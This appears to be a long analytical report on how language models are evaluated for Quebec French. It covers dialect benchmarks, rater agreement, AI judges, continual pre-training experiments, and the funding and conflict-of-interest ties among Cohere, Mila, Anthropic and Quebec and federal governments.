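In *AL-QASIDA*, researchers from Cohere and Johns Hopkins University found that models understood Arabic dialects better than they wrote them (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2024). They tested nine models on the everyday Arabic of eight countries, which differs from standard Arabic much more than Quebec French does from Metropolitan French. The models' fluency did not noticeably drop when they wrote in dialect, but they usually replied in standard Arabic anyway. One of the researchers needed 14 turns of conversation to get ChatGPT to answer in Egyptian Arabic. Cohere's Command models kept to the user's dialect better before their conversational training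 than after it, so that training may favour the standard language. The Laval tests of Quebec expressions could not detect a habit of replying in the standard language, because a model taking them only has to write a number.

### What does a grader have to check?

Suppose a patient asks a Montreal clinic's chatbot to move an appointment to the early afternoon. It might reply in any of these ways:

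- *Présentez-vous après le déjeuner avec votre carte Vitale.* ("Come after *déjeuner* with your *carte Vitale*.")
- *Attache ta tuque, on t'attend après le dîner !* ("Fasten your woolly hat, we're expecting you after *dîner*!")
- *Présentez-vous après le dîner avec votre carte d'assurance maladie.* ("Come after *dîner* with your health insurance card.")

The first reply is grammatical and polite, but it tells a Quebec patient to come after breakfast with a card that only France issues. The second gets the meal right, but it addresses a stranger as *tu* and caricatures Quebec speech. The third is acceptable. A grader therefore has to check facts, vocabulary, level of formality and caricature separately, because a single overall mark would not show which of these went wrong.

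*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues at Meta, 2025) separates such qualities. People rated answers in 47 language varieties from 1 to 5 for fluency, general tone, local tone, or how well the facts fitted the place. Many prompts describe a situation, such as asking for a second helping at a friend's family gathering, because the researchers think the style that sounds native depends on the listener. A grader in Quebec would also need to know who the reader is, since *tu* may suit a music app but annoy a bank's customers.

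Caricature is harder to score with these guidelines. They define local tone partly by the use of locally relevant expressions, so a literal-minded grader could reward a caricature for including them. People do not seem to judge dialect this way. In *DiaLLM* (2026), two annotators per variety compared texts that models had written in Indian, British and Australian English. For the Indian and British varieties, they usually recognised the adapted model's text as more dialectal than a standard model's. But a higher density of the features that training had rewarded did not make a text seem more dialectal to them, and they preferred more natural text with contractions. The evidence is weak with so few annotators, but it is a reason not to score Quebec French by counting Quebec words.

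### What did the National Research Council find?

Factual accuracy is the easiest of these qualities to grade, but a Canadian study shows how much work even that takes. *Évaluer et atténuer les différences de performance des GML*, which appeared at a conference in Nantes in 2026, compared how well models answer the same questions in English and French. Knowles, Azadi and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada, a federal body, did the study for the country's AI safety institute, outside the Cohere and Mila collaboration.

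The researchers wrote 104 requests in English about safety and regulations in Canada, and a native French speaker on the team translated them. There are 54 on Ontario's vaccination schedule and ten each on Quebec's winter tyre rules, driving licences in British Columbia, health insurance in Alberta, road rules in New Brunswick, and hunting and fishing in Nunavut.

For each request, the team took a reference answer from official sources and divided it into parts that a person could check one by one. One request is for the ages at which children in Ontario should receive the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus, pertussis, polio and Hib. The four parts of its reference answer are 2, 4, 6 and 18 months.

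The team tested three small models: Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, IBM's Granite 3.2 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Between two and five people read each answer, marked every passage that matched a part of the reference, and marked anything wrong. An answer counted as complete if more than half of its annotators found every part, and as erroneous if more than half found at least one error. The three models gave 312 answers in each language:

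| Result | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, with no error | 62 (20%) | 39 (13%) |
| Incomplete, with an error | 137 (44%) | 175 (56%) |
| Anything in between | 113 (36%) | 98 (31%) |

In French, the models gave about a third fewer fully correct answers and about a quarter more of the worst kind. The worst answers were more common in French for every topic, including Quebec's winter tyres, where one might expect French to have the advantage. But the tyre questions produced only 30 answers per language, too few to support a conclusion about Quebec alone. The full set is also less varied than it looks, because many requests reword another. For example, the ten on Alberta are five questions, each asked once with the insurance plan's full name and once with its acronym.

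Machine translation narrowed the gap. The researchers used Microsoft Word to translate each French request into English, gave the translation to the model, and translated the reply into Canadian French. This did not help every model equally. Granite gave six more fully correct answers than when it worked directly in French, but also nine more answers with an error. A single annotator judged the translated answers about vaccines, which make up more than half of the total. This method would carry a further risk in Quebec, where *dîner* means lunch. If the translation program renders it as "dinner", the model gets the wrong question.

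All three models are small. Knowles and colleagues report that large commercial models gave much better answers in later experiments, which still suggested that the gap persists. They did not grade vocabulary, formality or caricature, and they compared French with English rather than Quebec French with Metropolitan French. Their annotators did notice some wording faults, such as English vaccine names in French answers. Some answers also appeared to follow foreign advice. Ontario recommends the hepatitis B vaccine in grade 7, but some answers gave the American recommendation of the time, to vaccinate at birth.

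### How can one tell whether raters agree?

A score from human raters is only useful if another careful rater would give a similar one. Suppose two people each read 100 answers and decide whether a Quebec clinic could send them:

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| A rejects | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 80 answers, which sounds good. But two people who each approved 70 answers at random would also agree often. Both would approve 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the answers and both would reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the raters have covered:

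kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The same adjustment makes scores comparable across multiple-choice tests with different numbers of options. It matters most when raters approve nearly everything. If A and B each approved 90 answers and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa would be −0.11. They would never have rejected the same answer, so their 80% agreement would not help identify bad ones. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes this problem among AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. The judges gave most answers the same label, such as "safe", so their raw agreement made them look more reliable than they were.

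Annotators at the National Research Council agreed well by this measure. In French, the average kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.77 for finding the correct parts of an answer and 0.65 for deciding whether it contained an error. The English figures were 0.81 and 0.80. Knowles and colleagues are not sure why agreement was lower in French, but suggest it may be because some of the French annotators had less practice.

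Raters can also agree on tone. Whitehouse and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.83 for local tone, about the same as for facts. They recruited and screened native speakers from the region in question and gave them detailed guidelines with examples. Guidelines raise agreement partly by telling people what to look for, so untrained readers might agree less.

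### Can AI judges replace human raters?

An AI judge receives the question, the answer and usually a set of criteria, and returns a mark. It can grade thousands of answers cheaply, while the English-language annotators at the National Research Council each read 227 answers on average. The quality of its marks depends heavily on what it has to decide.

AI judges do well on simple questions. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), they assessed whether a model had complied with or refused a request for misinformation. Their agreement with human annotators was usually above 85%, and their results in French were consistently strong. Checking whether an answer names the right Quebec tribunal is a similarly narrow task, especially if the judge has a reference answer.

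Deciding which of two answers is better is much harder. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025), from Cohere's research lab, Cohere and Google, tested four AI judges against the votes of people who had compared pairs of chatbot answers in 18 languages other than English. Agreement (alpha) was 0.28 for GPT-4o, 0.26 for Cohere's Command A, 0.25 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.20 for Aya Expanse 32B. GPT-4o and Command A each came first in six languages, GPT-4 Turbo in five and Aya in one. The low figures are partly due to the votes, which came from ordinary users who had no common criteria and called 27% to 43% of the comparisons a tie, depending on the language.

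AI judges can also give different verdicts on the same answer in different languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same correct answers in up to 25 languages, so the verdicts should have been identical. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, averaged only about 0.3, and neither larger models nor models with multilingual training were reliably more consistent. But the low kappa makes the judges look less consistent than they were. On one task, Aya Expanse correctly accepted 97% of the answers and still had a kappa of 0.30. When a judge accepts nearly everything, chance agreement is very high, and a few rejections are enough to lower kappa.

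*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports a more worrying result for Quebec. In Bashkir, a language of Russia, AI judges' marks correlated somewhat with those of native speakers for grammar and coherence, but not significantly for whether the text was good Bashkir. On that last criterion, the judges even ranked two models in the opposite order from the speakers. French has far more training text than Bashkir, so judges should handle its grammar well. But a judge trained mostly on text from France could make the same mistake as the model it grades, and accept *déjeuner* for a midday meal in Montreal. Researchers could test this by changing only that word in a reply and seeing whether the mark falls.

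Few studies carry out such checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which has a co-author at Mila, surveyed 33 papers that used AI judges on several languages or on languages with little training text. Fifteen relied on a single family of models. One paper built a judge for five languages, including French, but compared it with human ratings only in English. The survey recommends validating a judge in each language, still having people grade at least a sample, and recording who they are. It also warns that AI judges tend to overrate text that the same model wrote, so Command A should not be the only judge of its own answers.

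Showing an AI judge two answers at once helps it identify the better one. In the Meta study, GPT-4.1 correctly identified the better answer, or a tie, 42% of the time when it marked answers separately and 59% when it saw them side by side. Whitehouse and colleagues then trained a judge that agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. But when the researchers used a trained judge to improve another model, AI judges overestimated the improvement compared with human raters. *DialectLLM* (2026), which used AI judges to score writing in dialects of English, advises using such scores only to compare models, preferably from the same family. Such scores could suggest which of two Cohere models writes better Quebec French, but not whether either is good enough for a ministry.

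### A checklist from Cohere's research lab

*Déjà Vu* also contains a checklist for evaluating models in several languages, based largely on decades of machine translation testing. Kreutzer and colleagues supported its main recommendations with experiments, several of which show how easily a choice of method can favour one model.

The researchers recommend prompts written in the language being tested. To test the effect of translation, they translated 250 prompts in each of five languages into another language and back, then had GPT-4o compare the answers of Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. Aya's share of wins was 18 percentage points higher than Gemma's with the original prompts, 20 points higher when Google Translate had translated them, and 32 points higher when a larger Aya model had. The researchers suspect that Aya had seen more translated text in training and coped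 better with its oddities. By this standard, the French requests in the National Research Council's study have a weakness because they are translations, though careful human ones.

The checklist also includes testing for statistical significance and using enough prompts to detect a difference. When the researchers compared Aya with a Qwen model, a few prompts were enough to show which model was better in Hebrew, but 300 were not enough in Chinese. Overall scores can also hide a model's weaknesses. Aya beat Qwen in most subjects but lost on mathematics, machine learning and puzzles. Kreutzer and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each task and language and examining actual errors.

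Finally, evaluators should publish the exact prompts, settings, answers and scores. One setting, temperature, controls how random a model's word choices are. In Portuguese, Aya lost to Qwen by 15 points at a temperature of 0.75 and won by 19 points at 1.0. Kreutzer and colleagues found this after running their main comparison at 1.0, and acknowledge that that setting had inflated Aya's results.

The checklist treats each language as a single unit. Its items cover whether the prompts represent every language and whether the measures suit each one, but not which variety of a language the prompts represent. A project on Quebec French could satisfy every item with prompts and raters from Paris. Replacing "language" with "variety" throughout would fix most of this problem.

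### Does Cohere's Arabic measure offer a precedent?

Cohere has already tested whether a model replies in the right regional variety. Its technical report on the model, *Command A* (2025), includes scores for replies in Egyptian, Saudi, Syrian and Moroccan Arabic. The measure, called ADI2, comes from *AL-QASIDA* and combines the outputs of two programs:

ADI2 = (how dialectal the reply is, from 0 to 1) × (probability that it is from the right country)

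If a reply is 0.8 dialectal and has a 0.5 probability of being Egyptian, it scores 0.40. A reply in pure standard Arabic scores zero for every country. On a scale of 0 to 100, Command A averaged 24.2 when the user wrote in a dialect and 33.5 when the user asked in English for a reply in dialect. GPT-4o scored 15.8 and 24.7, and Cohere's earlier Command R+ scored 1.9 and 6.1. Even a perfect reply may fall well short of 100, because many sentences are equally natural in neighbouring countries and the second program divides its probability among them. Robinson and colleagues therefore also calculated a score for each wider region.

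Cohere could train similar programs to tell Quebec French from Metropolitan French, but a higher score would not always be better. The reply about the woolly hat would probably score higher than the one a clinic should send. It would make more sense to score real letters from Quebec clinics and messages between friends, and check whether the model's writing falls within the range of scores for each situation. The score also wouldn't measure whether a reply is true or helpful. Robinson and colleagues used human raters to judge how well models understood requests in dialect, because they considered AI judges less accurate for varieties with little text.

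### Whose judgement counts in Quebec?

Quebecers do not all speak alike. When Beauchemin and colleagues collected words for their test, they searched separately for expressions from Saguenay, Beauce, Montreal, Mauricie, Abitibi and Gaspésie. Speech also varies with age, and the twelve students who judged the sentence pairs in QFrBLiMP do not represent retired people. Many French speakers in Montreal grew up in Haiti, North Africa or France, and an idiom that pleases someone in Beauce may puzzle them. A public body writes to all of these people, so it has good reason to prefer plain wording to regional expressions. Researchers who hire raters should therefore report where they live, how old they are and where they learned French.

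In such a mixed group, some disagreement reflects different preferences rather than mistakes. For example, the two raters with a kappa of 0.52 might be 25 (A) and 70 (B). If the ten answers that only A approved all say *tu*, and the ten that only B approved all say *vous*, each rater is consistently applying a different rule. Asking them to grade the same answers again a few weeks later would help confirm this, because a careless rater would change many verdicts.

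Disagreements about facts can be settled by checking a source, such as the official schedule for the age at which a vaccine is given. The National Research Council's team removed one English annotator whose agreement with the others was low (kappas of 0.34 and 0.24), which was reasonable because every answer had a reference. The overall pattern was the same with that person included. But removing raters for low agreement about tone could exclude a panel's only rater from Gaspésie for disagreeing with eleven people from Montreal.

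Even a single sentence can belong to more than one variety of a language. Robinson and colleagues cite a check of a program that assigned each Arabic sentence to a single country. The check found that 66% of the program's supposed errors were not errors, because a sentence labelled Jordanian, for example, may be just as natural in Syria. Many French sentences are likewise as natural in Quebec as in France, so a rater who answers "both" should not be marked wrong.

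A majority vote, which the National Research Council's team used for its facts, would hide differences between groups of raters in judgements of tone. Publishing the approval rate for each group would be more useful. Suppose 90% of younger raters and 40% of older ones approve one answer, while 65% of each group approve another. If the groups are the same size, both answers average 65%. A company could improve the first answer by adapting its tone to the customer, but the second probably has a fault that people of any age notice.

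## Does training on Quebec text help?

If models do worse on Quebec expressions because they were trained on too little Quebec text, training them on more of it should help. Researchers at Concordia University in Montreal and Université Laval tested this in two studies outside the Cohere and Mila collaboration. (Richard Khoury of Laval, a co-author of both, lists Mila among his research networks on his Université Laval page.) One small model learned a useful number of Quebec expressions, mainly from old books. The other models improved little or got worse.

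### How continual pre-training works

Continual pre-training repeats the first stage of a model's training with new text. For each token in a passage, a program checks the probability the model gave it, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more likely next time. If a Quebec novel contains *on soupe à six heures* ("we have supper at six"), *soupe* becomes slightly more probable after *on*. The text needs no labels, so ordinary books and forum posts will do. The same adjustments can also damage an ability the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

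Adjusting every number in a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that cost. A model stores its numbers in large grids called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and learns a correction from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

adjusted matrix = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, which was 2 in both Quebec studies. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% as many as W, but their product is the same size as W, so it can be added to W. Every row of this correction is a mixture of the same 16 rows, so LoRA can make only fairly simple changes.

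### The first attempt

Khan and colleagues released the first study in October 2025 and published it at a language resources conference in May 2026. They collected 86.6 million tokens of Quebec text, about a fiftieth of what another team had used to adapt a model to Basque. About 60% was formal text from Wikipedia articles about Quebec, public-domain books and the Quebec City newspaper *Le Soleil*. The rest was informal, and two-thirds of that came from one web forum, Dépotoir. Transcribed speech made up less than 1% of the total.

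Khan and colleagues trained a chat version of CroissantLLM and two Llama models on Quebec text for up to six passes, using one or two graphics cards and changing under 1% of each model's parameters. After six passes, all three models had a higher average score on the four Laval tests of Quebec French. The researchers reported substantial gains and released the models, which they describe as the first for Quebec French.

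The scores themselves, given as macro-F1, are much less impressive:

- CroissantLLM's average rose by 4.5 points, entirely because of QFrCoLA, the test that labels sentences as acceptable or not. Its score there went from 27.3% to 46.2%, but tossing a coin would earn about 48%.
- On the minimal pairs of QFrBLiMP, the larger Llama model scored 32.4% both before and after training, which is what a program gets by always giving the same answer.
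- On QFrCoRE, the test of Quebec expressions, no model exceeded 8.9%, and guessing earns about 10%.

The models may have learned something that these scores don't reflect. Before any training on Quebec text, the smaller Llama model scored 1.8% on Quebec expressions in this study and 31.9% in the next one. This 30-point difference is presumably due to how researchers obtained and scored the answers, and it is far larger than any effect training had on scores for that test in either study.

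Khan and colleagues suspected that the forum posts in their training data had taught the models to accept wording that the OQLF rejects, and they suggested training on formal text alone.

### Nine models, 30 million tokens each

*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, which appeared in November 2026, tests that idea. Eeham Khan, Richard Khoury and Leila Kosseim trained nine models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on exactly 30 million tokens each from the same collection. Because the amount was fixed, a difference between two runs of the same model must come from the kind of text. They ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

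The table from *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* gives each model's score on Quebec expressions before training and the change, in percentage points, after training on only formal or only informal text. The last column gives the change on Metropolitan expressions after informal training.

| Model | Quebec expressions, before | Change, formal text | Change, informal text | Metropolitan expressions, informal text |
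|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroissantLLM 1.35B | 27.5% | +8.2 | +0.7 | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 30.2% | +1.5 | −3.4 | +4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.5% | +0.6 | −4.0 | +5.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 31.9% | +1.4 | −4.3 | +2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.7% | +1.4 | −4.3 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.0% | +0.1 | −6.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33.7% | +1.5 | −3.8 | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.9% | −1.4 | −3.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 39.1% | −2.2 | −7.8 | +6.5 |

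Training on formal Quebec text raised CroissantLLM's score from 27.5% to 35.7%, while training on informal text raised it only to 28.2%. Informal text lowered every other model's score. The two strongest models scored lower even after training on formal text.

The researchers' conclusion that weaker models benefit most depends heavily on CroissantLLM. The other eight models gained 0.4 points on average from formal text, and Qwen2.5 7B gained as much as the 0.5B version, which had started lower. With 4,633 questions, luck in the choice of questions can move a single score by about 1.4 points either way, so most of these changes are too small to rank. CroissantLLM also comes from a different family, built for French and English, which might matter more than its low starting score.

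For an organisation choosing a model, the starting score matters at least as much as the gain from training. Qwen2.5 14B without Quebec training beat all nine models after formal training. Switching from CroissantLLM to Qwen2.5 14B would add 11.6 points, compared with 8.2 from training CroissantLLM, though the larger model costs more to run.

Training on either kind of text had little effect on grammar, with no model's score on QFrBLiMP changing by more than two points. This gives little support to the fear that forum posts would undo a model's grasp of the official norm. However, the study does not report separate results for anglicisms, where everyday usage and the OQLF differ most.

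### Which texts made the difference?

To find out which training text CroissantLLM had learned from, the researchers varied the mix of formal and informal text. As they replaced formal text with informal text a quarter at a time, the model's score on Quebec expressions fell from 35.7% with only formal text to 33.9%, 33.7%, 32.2% and finally 28.2% with only informal text. Doubling the even mixture to 60 million tokens raised its score by only 0.1 points, to 33.8%. That mixture contained as much formal text as the formal-only run, plus 30 million tokens of informal text, but scored 1.9 points lower, so the informal text apparently did some harm.

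The researchers then removed one kind of text at a time from the full collection, keeping the total at 30 million tokens. Removing the literature lowered the score from 33.7% to 28.3%, close to the model's starting score. Removing Wikipedia, which is twice as large as the literature, left the score almost unchanged at 33.8%. Removing the news or the forums raised it by about a point.

This effect is large given that literature makes up only 18% of the collection. The researchers suggest that the books, none later than 1960, contain the traditional expressions that QFrCoRE tests. They tested the removals on only one of the nine models.

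Dépotoir, a single forum, supplied 20 million of the 30 million tokens in the informal-only runs, while transcribed speech supplied 0.7 million. The losses may therefore reflect how that forum's users write more than everyday Quebec French. A larger collection of recorded conversation would be a fairer test.

The design of the test might also explain the result. The researchers scored answers by probability, and only the true definitions in QFrCoRE were written by people, so training on literary prose might make those definitions more probable whatever the expression. The researchers argue that because the Quebec and Metropolitan tests share a format, scores moving in opposite directions must reflect knowledge of the language. But the true definitions in the two tests come from different sources and may differ in style. Running the test without the expressions, before and after training,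 would help settle this.

### What did the averages hide?

After formal training, CroissantLLM's average score on four general French tests fell slightly, from 41.9% to 40.2%. But its score on one of them, Fr-BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from 56.2% to 37.7%. Gains of about six points each in judging film reviews and recognising paraphrases offset most of that loss in the average.

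The 18.5-point drop on Fr-BoolQ is too large to be due to chance. With only 178 questions, the test has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way.

It is less clear whether CroissantLLM lost reading ability. Half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no", so guessing would score about 50%, and the model's original 56.2% was only about 6 points higher. Always giving the same answer would score 33.3% on macro-F1, close to the model's 37.7% after training. The model may have gone from little better than guessing to answering nearly every question the same way, in which case it had little reading ability to lose, at least as this test measures it. Counting its "yes" answers before and after training would help to decide.

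The same doubt applies to the remedy the researchers tried, called replay, which mixes general text back into the training to protect old abilities. When general French replaced half of an even mixture of formal and informal Quebec text, the reading score rose from 40.8% to 50.1%, which is still no better than guessing. The result for Quebec expressions is more encouraging. That score held at about 33.7%, although the model had trained on half as much Quebec text. The score on film reviews fell by 7.7 points. The average score barely moved, so replay would seem to have had no effect if judged by the average alone.

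Testing only on Metropolitan French would have been just as misleading. Training on informal text improved the models' scores on Metropolitan expressions, and a team without a Quebec test could have mistaken those gains for a better understanding of Quebec French.

### Can perplexity replace a test?

When no test exists for a dialect, developers often use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. They keep some dialect text out of training and check whether the model predicts it better afterwards. The CroissantLLM run without literature seems to show that this method can be badly misleading. It had the best perplexity on Quebec text in the study, 10.5 compared with 15.9 for the full collection, but the lowest expression score of all the removal experiments.

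*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* treats this as proof that perplexity is unreliable, but the two perplexity figures may come from different texts. The researchers set aside 5% of each source to measure perplexity. If they removed literature from this text as well as from the training text, what remained was probably easier to predict because it had no nineteenth-century novels. Their own explanation, that the removal simplified the text set aside, suggests that they removed literature from both.

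In the same run, perplexity on standard French rose from 9.7 to 11.7, which also suggests that the set of Quebec passages may have changed. It would be odd for a model to get worse at predicting standard French and so much better at predicting the same Quebec passages. The result is a good reason to measure every model on the same passages, source by source, but it is weaker evidence that a model can predict Quebec text better while understanding it less.

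### What the experiments leave open

The nine models are small and old by 2026 standards, and none is from Cohere. The researchers used a single LoRA setting with small updates, and they warn that it may underestimate what training can do for larger and stronger models. The study does not show what a company could achieve by adjusting all of a model's parameters and using far more text.

The researchers also did not test the models' writing. This is a serious gap, because developers who adapt a model to a dialect often want it to write in that dialect. The researchers propose human ratings of generated text as a next step.

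The tests also leave out knowledge of Quebec's institutions. Adding Wikipedia and news text did not improve results on the expressions in QFrCoRE, but a developer who dropped it for that reason could lose the text that a public service chatbot most needs to answer questions on subjects such as rent disputes.

Quebec's national library plans a databank of Quebec material for AI, starting with its own collections, Global News reported. The databank could supply useful training text if literature is as valuable as the CroissantLLM results suggest, but recent conversation will probably have to come from elsewhere.

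### Université Laval's plans for a Quebec model

Some researchers at Université Laval want to go further and create a Quebec language model. In November 2025, Christian Gagné, who directs the university's Institut intelligence et données (IID), called for new models that perform well in Quebec French, especially on expressions. He cited Apertus, a multilingual model from two Swiss universities, as proof that the idea can work (Université Laval, 2025), though he acknowledged that it was not the best-performing model.

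On 10 April 2026, the Quebec government announced C$2 million over two years for the institute. According to Université Laval (2026), part of the money will help set up a centre of expertise in generative AI to evaluate and specialise models for Quebec's language and culture. The rest goes to running costs, training programmes, work with companies and other research. Shared among all these purposes, C$2 million would cover little of the cost of training a model from scratch. Specialising an existing model, as Khan and colleagues did, is far cheaper.

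The project appears to be at an early stage. By 24 November, the IID (2026) website had a menu entry for the centre, which is only weak evidence that the centre is operating. Khoury discussed creating a Quebec model on 1 October in *Souveraineté numérique*, an episode of the podcast I.A. Café. The episode's description lists design, production and cost among the topics but gives no size, budget or release date for the model.

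The same description mentions a $1 million gift from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic gave the institute credits for using Claude, worth more than C$1 million (US$730,000), according to the university's announcement of 15 July (Université Laval, 2026). The credits will support, among other things, research on how well AI models handle Quebec French and the languages of First Peoples. The announcement does not mention building the Quebec model or any other, and credits for Claude do not pay for the processors needed to train one.

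The donated credits are worth almost 300 times the nearly US$2,500 that the Laval team had spent to run every proprietary model on all its tasks, although the credits cover only Claude. Khoury said the research would also look at culture and the values that leading models convey, which the Laval tests of grammar and expressions do not measure.

Laval and Mila, Cohere's partner in the Quebec project, are among several institutions receiving credits from Anthropic. Each will receive C$1 million in credits, according to BetaKit's *Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*. Anthropic told BetaKit that it would have no control over research directions or findings.

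## Who has a stake in the results, and can the evaluation be independent?

Cohere is more closely involved in the Quebec project than Anthropic is in the research it supports with credits, because Cohere's technical teams will work with Mila's researchers on ways to test the kind of product Cohere sells. Cohere also has ties to the two governments that fund Mila, and one of its senior executives is a member of the institute. These connections give readers good reason to ask who chose the questions and who decided what to publish, though they are not evidence of misconduct.

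### The governments' interests

On 9 June 2026, 13 days after the announcement with Mila, Quebec's Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology signed an exploratory agreement with Cohere. It provides for workshops and discussions on how the public service could use AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec partners with Canadian artificial intelligence company Cohere* (2026). The agreement involves no payment and does not oblige Quebec to buy anything. The government said it chose Cohere partly because the company is Canadian and has offices in Montreal.

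Exploratory agreements can still lead to sales. Cohere signed a similar one with the federal government in August 2025. Hemmadi reported that by March 2026 the company had two federal contracts, together worth $2.3 million, covering up to 3,400 licences for its North platform. BetaKit suggested that Quebec might likewise be defining a possible contract before seeking bids, and described cultural context from Quebec French as "a key asset for government use". A good score on a respected test could therefore help Cohere win business in Quebec.

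The ministry that signed the agreement may cease to exist before it can award a contract. Boudreau (2026) reports in *Le PQ démantèle le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique* that the new Parti Québécois government was dismantling the ministry on 2 November. Another part of the government will have to take over the agreement or let it lapse.

The federal government has more at stake. On 29 October, Prime Minister Mark Carney went to Mila to announce an equity investment of up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, which will make Canada a part-owner of the company. "It is in all our interests for Cohere to succeed", Carney said. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), the money will come in stages, and Cohere must report regularly on its commitments. These include at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada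 by 2030 and investment in Canadian research partnerships. The project with Mila could presumably count as one of those partnerships.

Federal bodies had already invested in Cohere. The company's investors include BDC, the federal development bank, and PSP Investments, which manages pension money for federal employees, according to the May announcement, which Mila also published. The government also uses Cohere's software and helps to fund Mila. Scientists at the government's National Research Council have measured how much worse models do in French than in English. None of the three models in that study came from Cohere, but if a later study included one, the government would be evaluating a model from a company it partly owns.

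Not everyone with a stake benefits from a flattering result. A ministry considering a chatbot benefits from learning that it gives wrong answers in French, though the same finding would embarrass the ministry after it had signed a contract. One test of Quebec French would probably have a negligible effect on the value of Ottawa's shares, since BetaKit cited a report of talks that would value Cohere at US$20 billion. Any pressure is more likely to come when Cohere is competing for a particular contract in Quebec.

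### Pineau's posts and Mila's ties

Joëlle Pineau, who spoke for Cohere in the announcement as its chief AI officer, is also a core academic member of Mila and a professor at McGill University. Her Mila profile, *Joelle Pineau*, gives all three posts in its biography, although its heading still lists her old job at Meta. The University of Ottawa's *Joëlle Pineau*, a page about her 2026 honorary doctorate, also confirms the three current posts. She also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment under the federal government's AI strategy. CIFAR, a research organisation, renewed the appointment in 2023, according to its page *Joelle Pineau*.

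Pineau's responsibilities at Cohere include Cohere Labs, the research arm behind much of the company's work on multilingual evaluation, as The Logic reported when she joined in August 2025. She therefore has authority over research at Cohere while also being a member of Mila. Many AI researchers hold both a university post and a company job, and Mila lists hers openly. The University of Ottawa describes her as an influential voice on reproducibility and open science, which would be useful in a project like this one. But if Cohere's models did badly, Mila's researchers would be in the awkward position of publishing unfavourable results about a colleague's employer. Mila could reduce this problem by giving someone with no post at Cohere the final say over its side of the project.

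Mila also has institutional ties to Cohere, whose Montreal office is in Mila's building. When Cohere announced the office in 2025, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Mila that the office was a chance to strengthen relations with the Montreal, Quebec and Canadian governments. But Mila is also due to receive credits from Anthropic, a Cohere competitor. It also depends on its scientific reputation to attract students and partners, and a test that looked biased towards Cohere would put that reputation at risk.

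### Why public bodies want such tests

Quebec's public bodies must generally write in French, so a chatbot that writes French badly is of little use to them. They have few measurements to rely on. In a document on digital trends, the Gouvernement du Québec (2026) cited the OECD's finding that nearly every member country uses AI in at least one area of government, but few administrations systematically evaluate its effects.

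Quebec also wants to depend less on foreign technology. The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Énoncé de politique de souveraineté numérique et d'approvisionnement en technologie de l'information* (2026) defines digital sovereignty as a state's ability to control its own infrastructure, technology and data. The minister at the time, Gilles Bélanger, announced projects worth more than $1.4 billion to reduce dependence on American technology companies and support local ones.

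The policy statement's eight aims cover subjects such as data hosting, open-source software, contracts and local expertise, but none concerns the quality of French. A Canadian product could therefore meet them all and still tell a Montreal patient to come after *déjeuner*, intended as lunch, when the word means breakfast in Quebec. A language test would show officials how much quality, if any, they give up by choosing a Canadian supplier.

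Jean-François Harvey of the Council of Canadian Innovators, a technology lobby group, welcomed Quebec's digital sovereignty plan but criticised "the incoherence coming from this government". In BetaKit's *Québec has a new digital sovereignty plan. Will it work?*, he cited a contract with the American firm Epic Systems for digital health records. He also asked that all local companies have access to the money, "not just a few hand-picked by a few folks". Harvey said this before Quebec signed its agreement with Cohere, and he was not discussing language tests. But if ministries came to rely on a test that Cohere had helped to design, smaller suppliers could reasonably ask to take it on the same terms.

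On 17 June, a committee advising Quebec's culture minister called for a provincial strategy on culture and AI. The strategy is one of 30 recommendations in *La souveraineté culturelle du Québec à l'ère de l'IA* (Beaudoin, Duhaime and colleagues, 2026), which also calls for the province to permanently monitor how visible its cultural content is online. L'Écho de Laval reported that Véronique Guèvremont, a law professor on the committee, was worried that French-language culture is hard to find in chatbots (*Québec a besoin de sa propre stratégie sur l'IA, conclut un comité*, 2026).

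Measuring visibility requires a different test from measuring language, because a model might write excellent Quebec French and still recommend only Hollywood films. A researcher could ask a chatbot in French for ten films to watch and count how many come from Quebec. Mila's lab with Télé-Québec, which is meant to help viewers discover Quebec programmes, is more relevant to visibility than a vocabulary test would be.

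### How a vendor could influence a test

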